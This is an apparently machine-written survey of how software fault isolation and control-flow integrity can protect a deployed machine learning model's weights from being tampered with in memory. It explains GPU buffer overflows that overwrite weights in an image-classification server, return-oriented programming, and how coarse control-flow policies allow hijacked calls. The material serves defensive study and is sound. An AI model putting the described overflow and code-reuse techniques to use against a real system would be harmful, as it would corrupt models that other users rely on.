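# Software fault isolation and control-flow integrity as protection for machine learning models against tampering

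## How a running model can be tampered with in memory

Software fault isolation, control-flow integrity and data-flow integrity are systems security techniques that limit what a program can do after something in it goes wrong. Software fault isolation (SFI) adds instructions to code to keep its memory accesses and jumps inside an assigned region. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks that each computed jump, call or return goes to a target that the program's policy allows. Data-flow integrity (DFI) checks, each time a value is read, that the instruction that last wrote it was allowed to do so. Researchers developed all three for ordinary programs on ordinary processors. A machine learning model in use is part of such a program, and its behaviour depends on a large block of numbers in memory, so the same techniques are relevant to the newer problem of unauthorised changes to a model while it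 runs.

The numbers in question are the model's weights, which training sets and which determine what the model computes. Kissner (2019), in *Hacking Neural Networks*, writes a single artificial neuron as

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the *x* values are inputs, the *w* values are weights and *b* is one more learned number. A network chains a great many of these. If a bug replaces *w*₁ with some other number, the arithmetic goes through just as before and the answer comes out different. Tampering, as the word is used here, means any unauthorised change to a model's weights, inputs, intermediate values or code while it is stored or running.

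### From the file to the GPU

A model begins as a file on disk. A server program reads the file into host memory, the memory attached to the main processor (CPU), and then usually copies the weights into the separate memory of a graphics processor (GPU), which does the heavy arithmetic. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe the usual arrangement for serving language models: the weights cross to the GPU when the service starts, occupy large contiguous stretches of its memory, and stay there for as long as the service runs. The GPU reads them for every request and never modifies them. So once loading has finished, any write to the weights of a deployed model is a mistake or an attack. (Training is different, since there the program rewrites the weights constantly.)

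Programs find things in memory by address. A pointer is a variable that holds an address, and an instruction that writes through a pointer writes to that address. Each running program, or process, has its own address space, the set of addresses its code can use. The hardware divides this space into fixed-size blocks called pages and looks each one up in a page table, which gives the page's location in physical memory and can also mark whether the program may write to it. Two processes have different page tables, so a stray pointer in one normally cannot reach the other's memory. Within a single process, however, the web framework, image decoder, mathematics library and model all share one page table, so code in any of them can write to any writable page.

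According to NVIDIA's *Unified and System Memory*, a single address space covers a process's host memory and the main memory of every GPU in the system, with a separate range of addresses for each. However, CPU code cannot write directly to memory that the program allocated for the GPU alone; it has to request a copy. A bug on the host side therefore threatens the weights mainly while they are still in host memory, or by corrupting the address or length that the program passes to a copy. Some recent Linux systems let GPU code reach all of the process's host memory through ordinary pointers, which weakens the separation in the other direction.

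### GPU programs and their memory

A program that runs on a GPU is called a "kernel", but it is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains that the host launches a GPU kernel as many parallel threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different data. The hardware handles them in warps, groups of 32 threads that normally execute the same instruction together. When a condition sends half of a warp's threads one way and half the other, the hardware switches off one half while the other works, which slows the warp down. Any defence that adds conditions to GPU code risks this slowdown.

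Programmers commonly write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++. The compiler turns CUDA code into PTX, an intermediate instruction language designed to work across GPU generations, and then turns PTX into SASS, the machine code that a particular GPU executes. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that the GPU's driver also contains a PTX compiler, so the second step can happen when the program runs. Applications and libraries can therefore include PTX, and a defender can add checks to it without the source code.

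A model's weights are stored in the GPU's global memory, which all threads of all kernels in a program can access. A buffer there lasts until the program frees it. Each thread also has its own local memory, which holds its stack. A function keeps its working variables on the stack, and sometimes its return address, the place where execution continues when the function ends. Global and local memory are in the same memory chips, and Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) found in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* that an out-of-bounds access in one can land in the other.

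Code is also stored in memory, as bytes that look no different from data. CPU systems mostly prevent a page from being writable and executable at the same time, so that an attacker who writes data cannot run it as instructions. Guo and colleagues tested NVIDIA GPUs from the Volta generation of 2017 to Ada Lovelace and found no such protection, with data pages executable and code pages writable.

### Memory errors

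A memory error is a read or write outside the memory a pointer may use, or after the program has freed that memory. The most familiar kind is the buffer overflow, a write that runs past the end of its buffer into adjacent memory.

GPU code makes out-of-bounds writes easy, as one of NVIDIA's own teaching examples shows. In this kernel, which adds two lists of numbers, each thread computes its own position in the list and adds one pair. Threads are launched in blocks of equal size, so adding 1,000 pairs with blocks of 256 takes four blocks, or 1,024 threads, which is 24 more than needed. An "if" statement in the kernel compares each thread's position with the length of the list and keeps the extra 24 idle. Without it, they would write 24 numbers past the end of the result. Neither the language nor the hardware requires the programmer to include this check. Kissner makes the same point about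 copies from host to GPU, and adds that writing the surrounding program in a safer language such as Python does not help, because the underlying copies and kernels still don't check bounds by default.

Memory errors can also depend on timing. Suppose a program frees an image buffer but keeps a pointer to it, then loads new weights into the same memory. A later write through that pointer changes the weights, even though the address is valid and using the pointer was legitimate before the program freed the buffer.

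Such errors often do not crash the program. In *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate error, and ran them on a workstation GPU and two data-centre GPUs, the A100 and the GH200. Ten of the programs read or wrote outside a buffer in global memory that the host had allocated in the normal way. All ten errors took effect on all three GPUs, and NVIDIA's memory checker, a debugging tool, flagged only two of them. The hardware detects no fault because an access can pass from one valid allocation straight into the next without crossing unmapped memory. The programs deliberately arranged their buffers, retrying until the target buffer was where they needed it, so the results show what happens when a target is within reach but give little indication of how often one is.

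### The image server

The running example is a server that receives images from users and returns a label for each, such as cat, bicycle or tumour. It keeps the incoming image and the model in GPU memory, runs one kernel to prepare the image, and runs another to classify it. Kissner draws this layout with the image buffer and the model side by side in global memory. Kissner explains that the preparation kernel has to alter the image, which rules out the GPU's read-only memory types, and that the model is far too big for the 64 kilobytes of constant memory.

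A buffer overflow can occur if the server reserves space for the image size the model expects but copies in however many bytes the user sends. Guo and colleagues mention a user who submits 512 × 1024 pixels to a model built for 256 × 512. At three bytes per pixel, the buffer holds 393,216 bytes and the image has 1,572,864, so 1,179,648 bytes overflow. If the weights start right after the buffer and take four bytes each, the overflow replaces 294,912 of them with pixel data, which the classification kernel will read as weights.

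A model whose weights have been altered can look normal from outside, because the same kernels run in the same order and the server returns a label in the usual format. The weights stay loaded between requests, so every later user gets answers from the altered model until someone reloads it. Guo and colleagues reduced the accuracy of some image classifiers to that of random guessing by changing weights in memory.

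Guo and colleagues had to plant their flaw because they found no overflow in the machine learning frameworks they used, which raises doubts about how realistic it is. That objection is now much weaker. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, automatically tested the GPU code of three major frameworks and found real out-of-bounds writes in PyTorch, several of them silent. They attribute the bugs to kernels that developers write by hand for speed, with intricate pointer arithmetic that goes wrong only for unusual settings. However, an outsider can't necessarily trigger a bug in a framework. The trigger that Li and colleagues print for one PyTorch operation requests an output tens of millions of elements wide, and that size is chosen by the server's developer, not normally by a person uploading a photograph.

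### A wrong write, a wrong jump, a wrong read

When the oversized image arrives, the copying code writes to the wrong place. Software fault isolation and bounds checking both act at this moment. Bounds checking compares an address with the start and end of the object it should point into. Whether either method protects the weights depends on which memory it lets the code write to. If the permitted region contains both the image and the model, the write will go through.

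Later, the classification kernel reads a weight and gets a value that the image-copying code wrote. The right kernel is reading the right address, but the value came from the wrong code. Data-flow integrity detects this by checking which code wrote the value. It can also catch tampering that involves no overflow, where a component has a valid pointer to the weights but should not be using it.

To make the program jump to the wrong place, the overflow must overwrite something other than weights, such as a return address or a function pointer (a variable that holds the address of code). Control-flow integrity (CFI) is designed to stop such jumps. But if the image overwrites only weights, every call and return still goes where it should, so CFI detects nothing. Security researchers call this a data-only attack. An attack can also combine both methods, as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues,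 where the planted overflow diverted a kernel, which then changed the weights. CFI could in principle have interrupted that attack, but not one in which the image simply overflows into the model.

### Who might do it

The remote user has the least access and can only send inputs and read replies. To change the weights, they need a memory error that an input can trigger and that can reach the weights or something that leads to them.

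A co-tenant is another customer whose programs run on the same GPU. On current hardware, a co-tenant is mainly a danger when the provider runs several customers' programs in one context. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) compares a context to a process on a CPU, because code in one context cannot access the memory of another. Each program ordinarily has its own context, but switching between contexts wastes time, so some sharing systems put several customers' programs into one, where each can read or modify the others' memory. NVIDIA's own sharing service, MPS, once had a similar weakness. On GPUs older than Volta, an out-of-range write by one process could change another's data without raising an error, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*. Volta gave each process an isolated address space.

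Plug-ins such as image decoders, custom model operations and third-party libraries run inside the server's own process and have the same access to memory. A buggy plug-in may corrupt the weights by accident, and a malicious one can write to them without needing a bug. Outside code that runs on the GPU poses a similar risk. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, considers attackers who supply their own GPU kernel, for example through WebGPU, an interface that lets web pages use the GPU. On systems where GPU code can reach host memory, such a kernel can also attack the host process.

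Finally, an attacker may cause hardware faults. Rowhammer flips bits in memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, so a weight can change without any instruction writing to it. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used it in *GPUHammer* to tamper with models on a GPU.

### What lies outside the subject

Runtime memory defences will not detect corruption that involves no improper memory access, such as changes made to the model file before the server loads it. RAND, a policy research organisation, recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures for stored weights. These let an operator confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but they do not protect against an overflow after loading.

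Poisoning a model's training data does not tamper with the running model in memory. Kissner imagines an attacker who publishes a dataset of network traffic in which their own new attack technique is labelled "normal traffic". A security company trains its product on the dataset, and the product then lets the attack through, even though its weights are unchanged since training. Misleading inputs don't tamper with memory either. An attacker can choose an image's pixels so that the model mistakes a cat for a bicycle, but if the image is the correct size, it fits its buffer and changes nothing else. Memory defences do apply when one user's overflow alters another user's image while it waits in memory, because that is tampering with an input.

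Integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the model without authority, is also separate from secrecy, meaning that nobody has copied it. CloakLM protects secrecy by scattering and shuffling the weights across the GPU's physical memory, so that a thief who dumps the contents of the memory chips gets fragments. The serving program still needs a working view of the whole model, so a bug in that program can overwrite weights. Jain and colleagues do not claim to stop an attacker who can modify the kernels that run there. Secrecy can make a precise attack harder, since Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the victim's weights are laid out, but an overflow can wreck the model without that knowledge.

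## Software fault isolation since 1993: limiting where code can write

An operator could protect the image server's model by moving the image decoder into its own process. This isolates the decoder well, but calls between processes are slow.

In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) set out to avoid slow calls between separate processes. To call a function in another process, a program has to enter the operating system, copy the arguments across, save the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots) and switch address spaces, then repeat all this on the way back. Even in highly optimised systems, this often took a hundred to a thousand times as long as an ordinary function call. Wahbe and colleagues had in mind programs that load other people's code. The database POSTGRES let users add data types written in C, and the publishing program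 Quark XPress accepted third-party extensions, which could corrupt its internal data. Such extensions exchange many short calls with the host program, so in separate processes they would spend much of their time switching.

Their alternative, software fault isolation, keeps the untrusted code in the same process and rewrites its instructions.

### The method step by step

The untrusted module gets its own two memory segments, one for code and one for data. Each segment is aligned so that all its addresses share the same upper bits, which identify the segment.

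A modified compiler then goes through the module's instructions. Some stores and jumps have fixed targets, which a tool can check in advance. But a store through a pointer, or a return from a function, gets its target only when the program runs, so the compiler puts extra instructions in front of it. One version compares the upper bits of the target with the label and raises an error if they differ. It takes four instructions and identifies the one at fault, which helps with debugging. The cheaper version, address masking, overwrites the upper bits with the label, whatever they were before, and takes two. (Guardian uses the same trick on GPUs under the name of address fencing.)

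Suppose the sandbox occupies the 256 megabytes from 0x20000000 to 0x2FFFFFFF, and the model's weights fill the 256 megabytes starting at 0x50000000. Each digit in this base-16 notation stands for four bits, so the first digit after 0x is the label. A bug in the decoder produces a store to 0x5A001234, which is inside the weights.

| Step | Address |
|---|---|
| Stray address | 0x5A001234 |
| After AND with 0x0FFFFFFF | 0x0A001234 |
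| After OR with 0x20000000 | 0x2A001234 |

The AND clears the first digit and the OR sets it to 2, so the write goes to the sandbox and leaves the weights intact. Neither operation changes an address that was already inside the sandbox, so a correct program behaves as before. However, the processor reports no error. The decoder has overwritten some of its own data and may crash later or return a garbled picture, with no record of which instruction caused it.

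A faulty jump could skip the masking and land directly on the store. To keep such a jump from writing outside the sandbox, Wahbe and colleagues reserve five registers for the added instructions, and the module's own code may not change them. Every masked store takes its address from a reserved register that always holds an address inside the sandbox, so a jump that skips the masking can write to the wrong place, but only within the sandbox. Leaving the compiler five fewer registers slowed programs by only 0.4% on average on a DECstation, a workstation with a MIPS processor.

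Before the module runs, a separate program called a verifier reads its machine code and rejects it if any computed store or jump lacks protection. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the verifier rejects the module if the compiler omits a mask. The module also cannot call the operating system directly, because it could then close or delete files that the rest of the process needs. It can leave its region only through a read-only table of permitted entry points.

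On the DECstation a call into the sandbox and back took 1.1 microseconds, against 0.1 for an ordinary function call and 205 for a round trip between two processes. In exchange, the sandboxed code ran 4.3% slower on average. Wahbe and colleagues express the net saving over separate processes as

$$\text{saving} = (1 - r)\,t_c - h\,t_d$$

where *t_c* is the share of time the program spends crossing between components, *t_d* is the share it spends in untrusted code, *h* is the slowdown of that code, and *r* is the sandbox's crossing time divided by the crossing time between processes. If crossings take 10% of the time and untrusted code the other 90%, the second term is 0.043 × 0.9, or 3.9%. The sandbox then wins as soon as its crossings are 39% faster, and theirs were more than a hundred times faster. In POSTGRES, on four queries that used add-on data types, it cost between 1.7% and 5.7%. They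 estimated 19% to 39% for separate processes.

### The policy, and why writes depend on jumps

Tan (2017), in *Principles and Implementation Techniques of Software-Based Fault Isolation*, states the goal formally. The sandbox has a data region from address *DB* to *DL* and a code region from *CB* to *CL*. There is also a set *SE* of safe external addresses, the entry points to trusted services. None of the three overlaps another. For every address *a* that the code reads or writes, and every target *t* that it jumps to, the policy requires

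$$a \in [DB, DL] \qquad\text{and}\qquad t \in [CB, CL] \cup SE.$$

The code cannot modify itself because all its writes land in the data region, and it cannot execute data because it cannot jump into that region.

The rule about writes would fail without the rule about jumps. The server's own code has not been rewritten, so if the decoder could jump into the server's weight-loading routine, it would run unmasked stores. The rule about jumps is itself too weak as written. A jump that lands between a mask and its store stays inside the code region, so the policy allows it, but the store can then write anywhere. Tan describes two remedies, reserved registers and a stricter rule that forbids jumps from landing between a protective instruction and the instruction it protects.

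The x86 processors in most personal computers made the stricter rule necessary. Their instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can make the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction that no verifier has checked. McCamant and Morrisett point out in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the 1993 technique applied only to processors with simpler instruction sets. Their system, PittSFIeld, divides the code into fixed-size blocks and keeps each mask in the same block as its store. It also masks jump targets so that a computed jump can land only at the start of a block. According to Tan, about half of PittSFIeld's slowdown comes from the do-nothing instructions that pad the blocks. Some later systems instead use a control-flow graph, which specifies where each jump may go.

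### Writes only, or reads as well

The 4.3% slowdown reported in 1993 is for masking only stores and jumps. When Wahbe and colleagues masked reads too, the slowdown rose to 21.8% on the DECstation and 17.6% on an Alpha machine. Programs read memory much more often than they write to it. In x86 measurements cited by Tan, about half of executed instructions accessed memory and only about a tenth wrote to it.

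Neural networks read memory especially often, because computing an answer requires reading every weight involved and writing far fewer results. One of the 1993 test programs, alvinn, trains a small neural network to steer a vehicle. The program ran 1.4% slower on the DECstation with stores and jumps masked, and 33.4% slower with reads also masked.

Restricting writes is enough to prevent tampering, because the sandboxed code can then read the weights but not change them. It could still leak them in its results, so an operator who also worries about theft has to restrict reads or keep the weights in another process. Google's Native Client masked only writes on ARM and 64-bit x86 because its sandboxed code ran in a separate process from the browser and so could not read the browser's secrets.

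### From Native Client to Lightweight Fault Isolation

The technique was first used on a large scale on the web. *Omniware* (Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe, 1995) applied it to code that web pages download. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) let web pages run ordinary compiled code in the browser. On 32-bit x86, it confined data accesses with segmentation, a hardware feature that checks every read and write against a base and a limit, so only jumps needed extra instructions. The average slowdown on SPEC2000, a standard set of processor benchmarks, was under 5%, and the worst was about 13%. The verifier took fewer than 600 C statements.

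Sehr, Muth and colleagues returned to software protection in 2010, in *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, because segmentation could not confine memory on 64-bit x86 and did not exist on ARM. On a Core 2 Quad, an Intel desktop processor, their protected programs ran 6.9% slower on average than normal 64-bit builds, with individual programs ranging from 43% slower to 43% faster. The faster ones gained from Native Client's 32-bit pointers, which use less memory and are unrelated to isolation. Compared with the faster of each program's normal 32-bit and 64-bit builds, the average slowdown was 14.7%.

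WebAssembly then replaced Native Client for this purpose in browsers, as *Gobi* (2019) recounts. It is a portable instruction format whose programs address memory as one numbered array. *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (2023) describes how a 64-bit host confines such a program by reserving a continuous range of addresses for it, so that an access beyond the usable part causes a hardware fault. Unlike masking, this stops the program at the bad access. But confinement usually depends on the correctness of the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code, and the fastest engines use LLVM, a compiler framework of over two million lines.

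In *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, Yedidia (2024) went back to checking the machine code itself. His system, LFI, gives each sandbox four gigabytes, so the lower 32 bits of an address are a position within the sandbox and the upper 32 bits are the label. On 64-bit ARM, a single instruction can combine the label with the lower half of any pointer. Many loads and stores can do this as part of their normal address calculation, so protecting the simplest accesses adds no overhead. On seven programs from the newer SPEC 2017 benchmarks, LFI's overhead was 6.4% on an Apple M1, while that of the WebAssembly engines was between 15.7% and 67.1%. The best WebAssembly result came from an engine that Yedidia had modified for speed.

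*Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* (Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025) reports the most recent average overheads. On ARM, leaving reads unprotected reduces the overhead from 6.9% to 1.6%. On x86-64 the reduction is much smaller, because confining jumps alone adds 4.4%.

| System | Processor | Benchmark | Writes and jumps | Reads too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahbe and colleagues, 1993 | MIPS (DECstation 5000/240) | C programs, including SPEC92 | 4.3% | 21.8% |
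| Wahbe and colleagues, 1993 | DEC Alpha 400 | same, less two programs | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| Native Client, Yee and colleagues, 2009 | 32-bit x86 | SPEC2000 | – | under 5% |
| Native Client, Sehr and colleagues, 2010 | ARM Cortex-A9 | SPEC2000, integer programs | about 5% | – |
| Native Client, Sehr and colleagues, 2010 | Intel Core 2 Quad | SPEC2000, integer programs | 6.9% | – |
| WebAssembly engines, Yedidia, 2024 | Apple M1 | SPEC 2017, 7 programs | – | 15.7–67.1% |
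| LFI, Yedidia, 2024 | Apple M1 | SPEC 2017, 14 programs | about 1% | 6.4% |
| LFI, Yedidia, 2024 | Google Cloud T2A (ARM) | SPEC 2017, 14 programs | about 1% | 7.3% |
| LFI, Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025 | 64-bit ARM | SPEC 2017 | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| LFI, Yedidia and Garfinkel, 2025 | x86-64 | SPEC 2017 | 5.5% | 7.1% |

Each percentage is the extra running time compared with the same programs without isolation. Benchmarks and compilers changed over the years, so small differences between rows mean little. All of these are general-purpose processor benchmarks, and the overhead could be different for a model's matrix arithmetic.

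This protection depends on the verifier, and verifiers have had bugs. Tan mentions a public contest in which participants found bugs in Native Client's verifier. Earlier versions of LFI's verifier also accepted instructions that changed registers in ways its developers had not expected. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, therefore used a computer to prove the ARM verifier correct. They went through all 2³² possible ARM64 instructions and examined each one the verifier accepts. They showed that if the reserved registers hold proper values beforehand, the instruction cannot reach outside the sandbox, and afterwards either the registers still hold proper values or the program has stopped. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two memory layouts and found no bugs in the verifier. The proof does not cover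 LFI's runtime, the trusted code that sets up the sandbox and handles its requests.

LFI is now being added to ordinary development tools. LLVM's documentation describes ARM support, including a mode that protects only writes, but lists the x86-64 rewrites for memory accesses and jumps as not yet implemented. According to Yedidia's abstract for a March 2026 talk, which Karp (2026) forwarded to a mailing list in *Fwd*, Android plans to use LFI in its media software.

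### Sandboxing parts of a model server

An image decoder is a natural candidate for sandboxing because it interprets bytes that strangers send. If the server runs the decoder in a sandbox and keeps the weights outside, a buffer overflow in the decoder can damage only the decoder's own memory. According to Yedidia and Garfinkel, Firefox similarly runs its font rendering, audio playback, decompression, XML parsing and spell checking in WebAssembly sandboxes, and by December 2021 it did so on all platforms, for about 200 million users. Fast decoders often contain hand-written machine instructions, which LFI can accept but WebAssembly can't. Yedidia and Garfinkel tested LFI on dav1d, a video decoder that is 85% assembly code.

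For a decoder, though, a separate process may work just as well. On a Pixel 7 phone, Yedidia and Garfinkel measured 23 nanoseconds for a call into an LFI sandbox and 6.8 microseconds for a switch between processes. If decoding a picture takes five milliseconds, two process switches add less than 0.3% to that time. The sandbox's speed matters more for a component that the server calls thousands of times per request.

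A model-file parser is a slightly different case, because its job is to produce weights. If a server already holds one model and an attacker posing as a customer uploads another in a file that exploits a bug in the sandboxed parser, the attacker can corrupt the uploaded model, which they supplied anyway, but not the one already on the server. The parser would also have to hand over large models in pieces. For example, a model with seven billion two-byte weights occupies 14 gigabytes, which does not fit in a four-gigabyte sandbox.

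Isolation that restricts only writes suits custom operators, the add-on functions that each perform one step of a model's computation. An operator can read the weights without copying them into the sandbox, and it writes its results to its own region. A malicious operator cannot alter the weights, but it can still falsify every answer that passes through it by writing false results.

Many operators also start work on the GPU, where masks in CPU code have no effect. The trusted runtime would have to check the destination whenever an operator requests a copy to the GPU, and GPU code would need its own protection.

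Software fault isolation cannot protect weights from faulty code that is allowed to write them. A training step, or a routine that converts weights to a more compact format, needs the weights in its data region, where the policy allows writes to any address. Sotoudeh and Yedidia note that a program may run past the end of its own arrays as long as it stays in the sandbox. *Walma* (2026) addresses this problem for WebAssembly by turning a module's memory into images and training a classifier to recognise corruption. Checking every pointer against the object it belongs to would stop many of these errors, but *PTSan* (2026) reports that such checks slow SPEC CPU 2017 by an average of 57.2% on x86-64.

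### Data that comes back from the sandbox

The server still has to use what the decoder returns. An attacker who has taken over the sandboxed decoder can make it report a picture larger than the server's buffer. If the server copies that many pixels without checking, the same overflow happens in trusted code outside the sandbox.

Firefox uses a tool called RLBox to make this mistake harder. It marks every value from a sandbox as tainted, and the program will not compile unless the programmer writes code to check each one before it is used. RLBox cannot ensure that the check is a good one. A check on the size, for example, would not detect a picture with the right dimensions but the wrong contents.

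Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025), in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*, tested V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. V8 keeps most JavaScript objects in a sandbox and is designed on the assumption that an attacker controls everything there. Their tool altered values as trusted code read them from the sandbox, then checked for memory errors outside it. They found 19 security bugs in how trusted code handled these values. Some were "double fetches", in which trusted code reads a value, checks it, and then reads it again after the attacker has had time to change it. Trusted code can prevent this by copying the value out once, then checking and using the copy.

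V8 is a hard case because a vast amount of trusted code handles sandboxed objects. An image decoder is easier, because it returns a width, a height, a pixel format and an array of pixels, and a programmer can check the sizes in a few lines. A custom operator that exchanges many buffers with its framework is in between. Tan describes another problem with such interfaces. The sandbox's data region is one continuous range, but the buffers that two components exchange may be scattered among others that the sandboxed code should not touch.

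### Use with machine learning libraries

Deployed software fault isolation is much harder to find around machine learning libraries than in browsers. The clearest examples come from small devices, and the most established design leaves the library outside the sandbox. *TinyContainer* (2026) describes WASI-NN, an interface through which a WebAssembly program hands a model file to its host, which then runs the model with a library such as TensorFlow Lite Micro or ONNX Runtime. The sandbox protects the host from the program's code, but the library parses the model file and holds the weights outside the sandbox, so a bug in its parser could overwrite them.

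An alternative design compiles the model to machine code and places it inside the WebAssembly container. A memory error in the model's code then cannot spread to the host, but if the weights are in the container's writable memory, a bug in the container's application code can still change them. *TinyContainer* itself installs the model code on the host in advance, which is lighter than a full library but fixes the types of model the device can run. None of the three designs isolates the weights from the code that parses or processes them.

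## Control-flow integrity since 2005: limiting where execution can jump

Software fault isolation restricts jumps mainly so that a module cannot skip its own masks. Control-flow integrity relies entirely on restricting jumps. It needs no boundary between trusted and untrusted code, so it can also cover the parts of a model server that must stay outside a sandbox, such as the code that loads the weights.

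### Reusing code that is already there

Once CPU systems stopped executing data pages, attackers could no longer run instructions they had put into a buffer, so they began reusing code already in the program.

In the simplest version, the attacker replaces a return address with the address of an existing library function, such as one that runs a shell command. Return-oriented programming uses smaller pieces of existing code, each a few instructions long and ending in a return. A return takes its destination from the stack, so an attacker who controls the stack controls which piece runs next. Burow, Carr and colleagues explain in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016) that the hardware does not usually require a return to match an earlier call, so a corrupted return can go to any address in the program. With enough pieces, the attacker can carry out any computation, including one that finds a model's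 weights and rewrites them. Non-executable data pages do not prevent this, because every instruction that runs is part of the original program.

### Labels and checks

In *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005), Abadi, Budiu and colleagues proposed restricting a program to the paths in its control-flow graph. The graph's nodes are stretches of code, and its edges are the jumps, calls and returns the program may make between them. A tool works out the graph in advance from the source code or the machine code.

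Most edges need no runtime check because the instruction contains a fixed destination. The dangerous ones are indirect transfers, such as returns and calls through function pointers, which get their destination from a register or from memory. The tool inserts a label, a number with no effect on the computation, at every place where an indirect transfer may land. It also inserts a check before every indirect transfer to compare the label at the destination with the expected one and stop the program if they differ.

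The guarantee is strong. Even an attacker who can change anything in data memory, at any moment, cannot make execution leave the graph. Abadi and colleagues proved this for a simplified machine, in which the attacker may rewrite all of data memory between any two instructions. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The program cannot write to its own code. Otherwise an attacker could erase the checks.
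- The program cannot execute data. Otherwise an attacker could write new code with the right label in front of it.
- The labels are unique, so their bit patterns appear nowhere else in the code except in the checks. Otherwise a check might accept an accidental match.

The registers that the checks use must also be safe from tampering. Programs that generate code while running make these assumptions harder to meet, so a server that compiles parts of a model this way needs extra care. The NVIDIA GPUs that Guo and colleagues tested have writable code and executable data, which violates the first two assumptions.

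The 2005 prototype rewrites compiled Windows programs without their source code. A small verifier then checks the rewritten program, as in software fault isolation. On a Pentium 4, rewritten programs from the SPEC2000 benchmarks ran 16% slower on average than the originals, and the worst ran 45% slower.

Abadi and colleagues also analyzed well-known attacks by hand. In one, which closely resembles the image server's problem, a malicious picture exploited a flaw in the JPEG code of Windows to overwrite a pointer to an object. The program later used that object to decide which function to call, and a label check at that call could have stopped the attack. They concluded that CFI would have stopped every attack they studied except Nimda and a few like it, which exploited faulty parsing of text such as web addresses to make a program launch a dangerous executable. The programs already had a legitimate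 path to the launching code, so these attacks used only jumps that the control-flow graph allowed.

CFI can also reduce the overhead of software fault isolation. If no jump can land in the middle of a loop, one mask before the loop can protect every memory access inside it. On a small list-searching program, confining reads and writes this way added 22% overhead, compared with 140% and 260% for two earlier systems. However, Abadi and colleagues did part of the code rewriting by hand.

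### Coarse and fine policies

Suppose the image server runs its model on the CPU and has two function pointers. The "decode" pointer holds the address of either the JPEG decoder or the PNG decoder, depending on the uploaded file. The "update" pointer, which the server uses when its operator installs a new model, holds the address of the weight loader. The graph has three permitted calls:

- decode → JPEG decoder
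- decode → PNG decoder
- update → weight loader

A user uploads a JPEG that overflows its buffer and changes the decode pointer. The result depends on the pointer's new value and on the policy. A coarse policy gives the two decoders and the weight loader the same label, while a fine one gives the weight loader a different label from the decoders.

| Where the decode pointer now leads | No CFI | Coarse policy | Fine policy |
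|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the weight loader | allowed | refused | refused |
| Start of the weight loader | allowed | allowed | refused |
| PNG decoder, although the file is a JPEG | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The coarse policy allows the call to the weight loader because the destination is a real function with the right label. The server might then install the uploaded bytes as its new model. The fine policy blocks that call, but it cannot block a call to the PNG decoder, because the decode pointer sometimes legitimately points there.

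A fine-grained policy depends on an accurate control-flow graph. The analysis often cannot tell which functions a pointer may point to, and it has to allow too many because refusing a legitimate call would crash the program. *Program Hardening*, a set of UC Riverside course slides, points out that overlaps between pointers' allowed targets cause further trouble. If the update pointer could also legitimately lead to the PNG decoder, the basic scheme would have to give all three functions the same label, and the wrong call would be allowed again. Duplicating the shared function or giving it two labels would solve this. The 2005 prototype didn't attempt such precision and let every indirect call reach any function whose address the program uses as a value.

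### Why returns need a shadow stack

Labels restrict returns less tightly than calls. Suppose the JPEG decoder and the weight loader call the same copying function. That function must be able to return to either, so the code after both calls has the same label. If an attacker changes the return address while the JPEG decoder is calling the function, it can return into the middle of the weight loader and still pass the check. A function such as the standard memory allocator may have a very large number of callers, and its return could go to any of them.

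A shadow stack holds a second copy of each call's return address in a protected area that normal writes cannot reach. When a function returns, its destination is checked against that copy. Abadi and colleagues kept their shadow stack in a separate hardware segment. Combined with labels, it made programs 21% slower on average than the unprotected originals, compared with 16% for labels alone. Practical versions often have to be a little looser because error handling can abandon several functions at once, so they accept a return to any function still waiting for a call to finish, not only the most recent one.

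Some later designs left out the shadow stack to run faster. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) found in *Control-Flow Bending* that this was a mistake, because adding a shadow stack stopped attackers from running arbitrary code in three of the six programs they studied.

### Checks added by compilers

Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler, restricts indirect calls by function type, which is defined by the kinds of values a function takes and returns. According to *SoK* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024), Clang collects the functions of each type in a table. Before an indirect call, the program checks that the pointer leads into the table for the expected type.

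Type matching is finer than a single label, but its precision depends on the types programmers gave their functions. If the two decoders and the weight loader all take a block of bytes and a length and return a status code, they have the same type, and Clang would allow the wrong call. Giving the weight loader a different type would block it.

Microsoft's Control Flow Guard, released in 2014, is coarser. Windows keeps a map of all functions that a program may call indirectly, and any protected call can reach any of them, as under the coarse policy in the table. A successor, eXtended Flow Guard, also compares types, but in 2024 Becker and colleagues found it only in preview versions of Windows. Neither Clang CFI nor Control Flow Guard checks returns, which need a separate shadow stack.

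Burow and colleagues measured several of these schemes on one server with the SPEC CPU2006 benchmarks, comparing each with the same compiler without CFI.

| Scheme | What it checks | Average overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 prototype | indirect calls, jumps and returns | 16% | Abadi and colleagues |
| 2005 prototype with shadow stack | the same, with exact returns | 21% | Abadi and colleagues |
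| Clang CFI, version 3.7 | C++ virtual calls only | 1.1% | Burow and colleagues |
| Clang CFI, version 3.9 | virtual calls and function pointers | 4.4% | Burow and colleagues |
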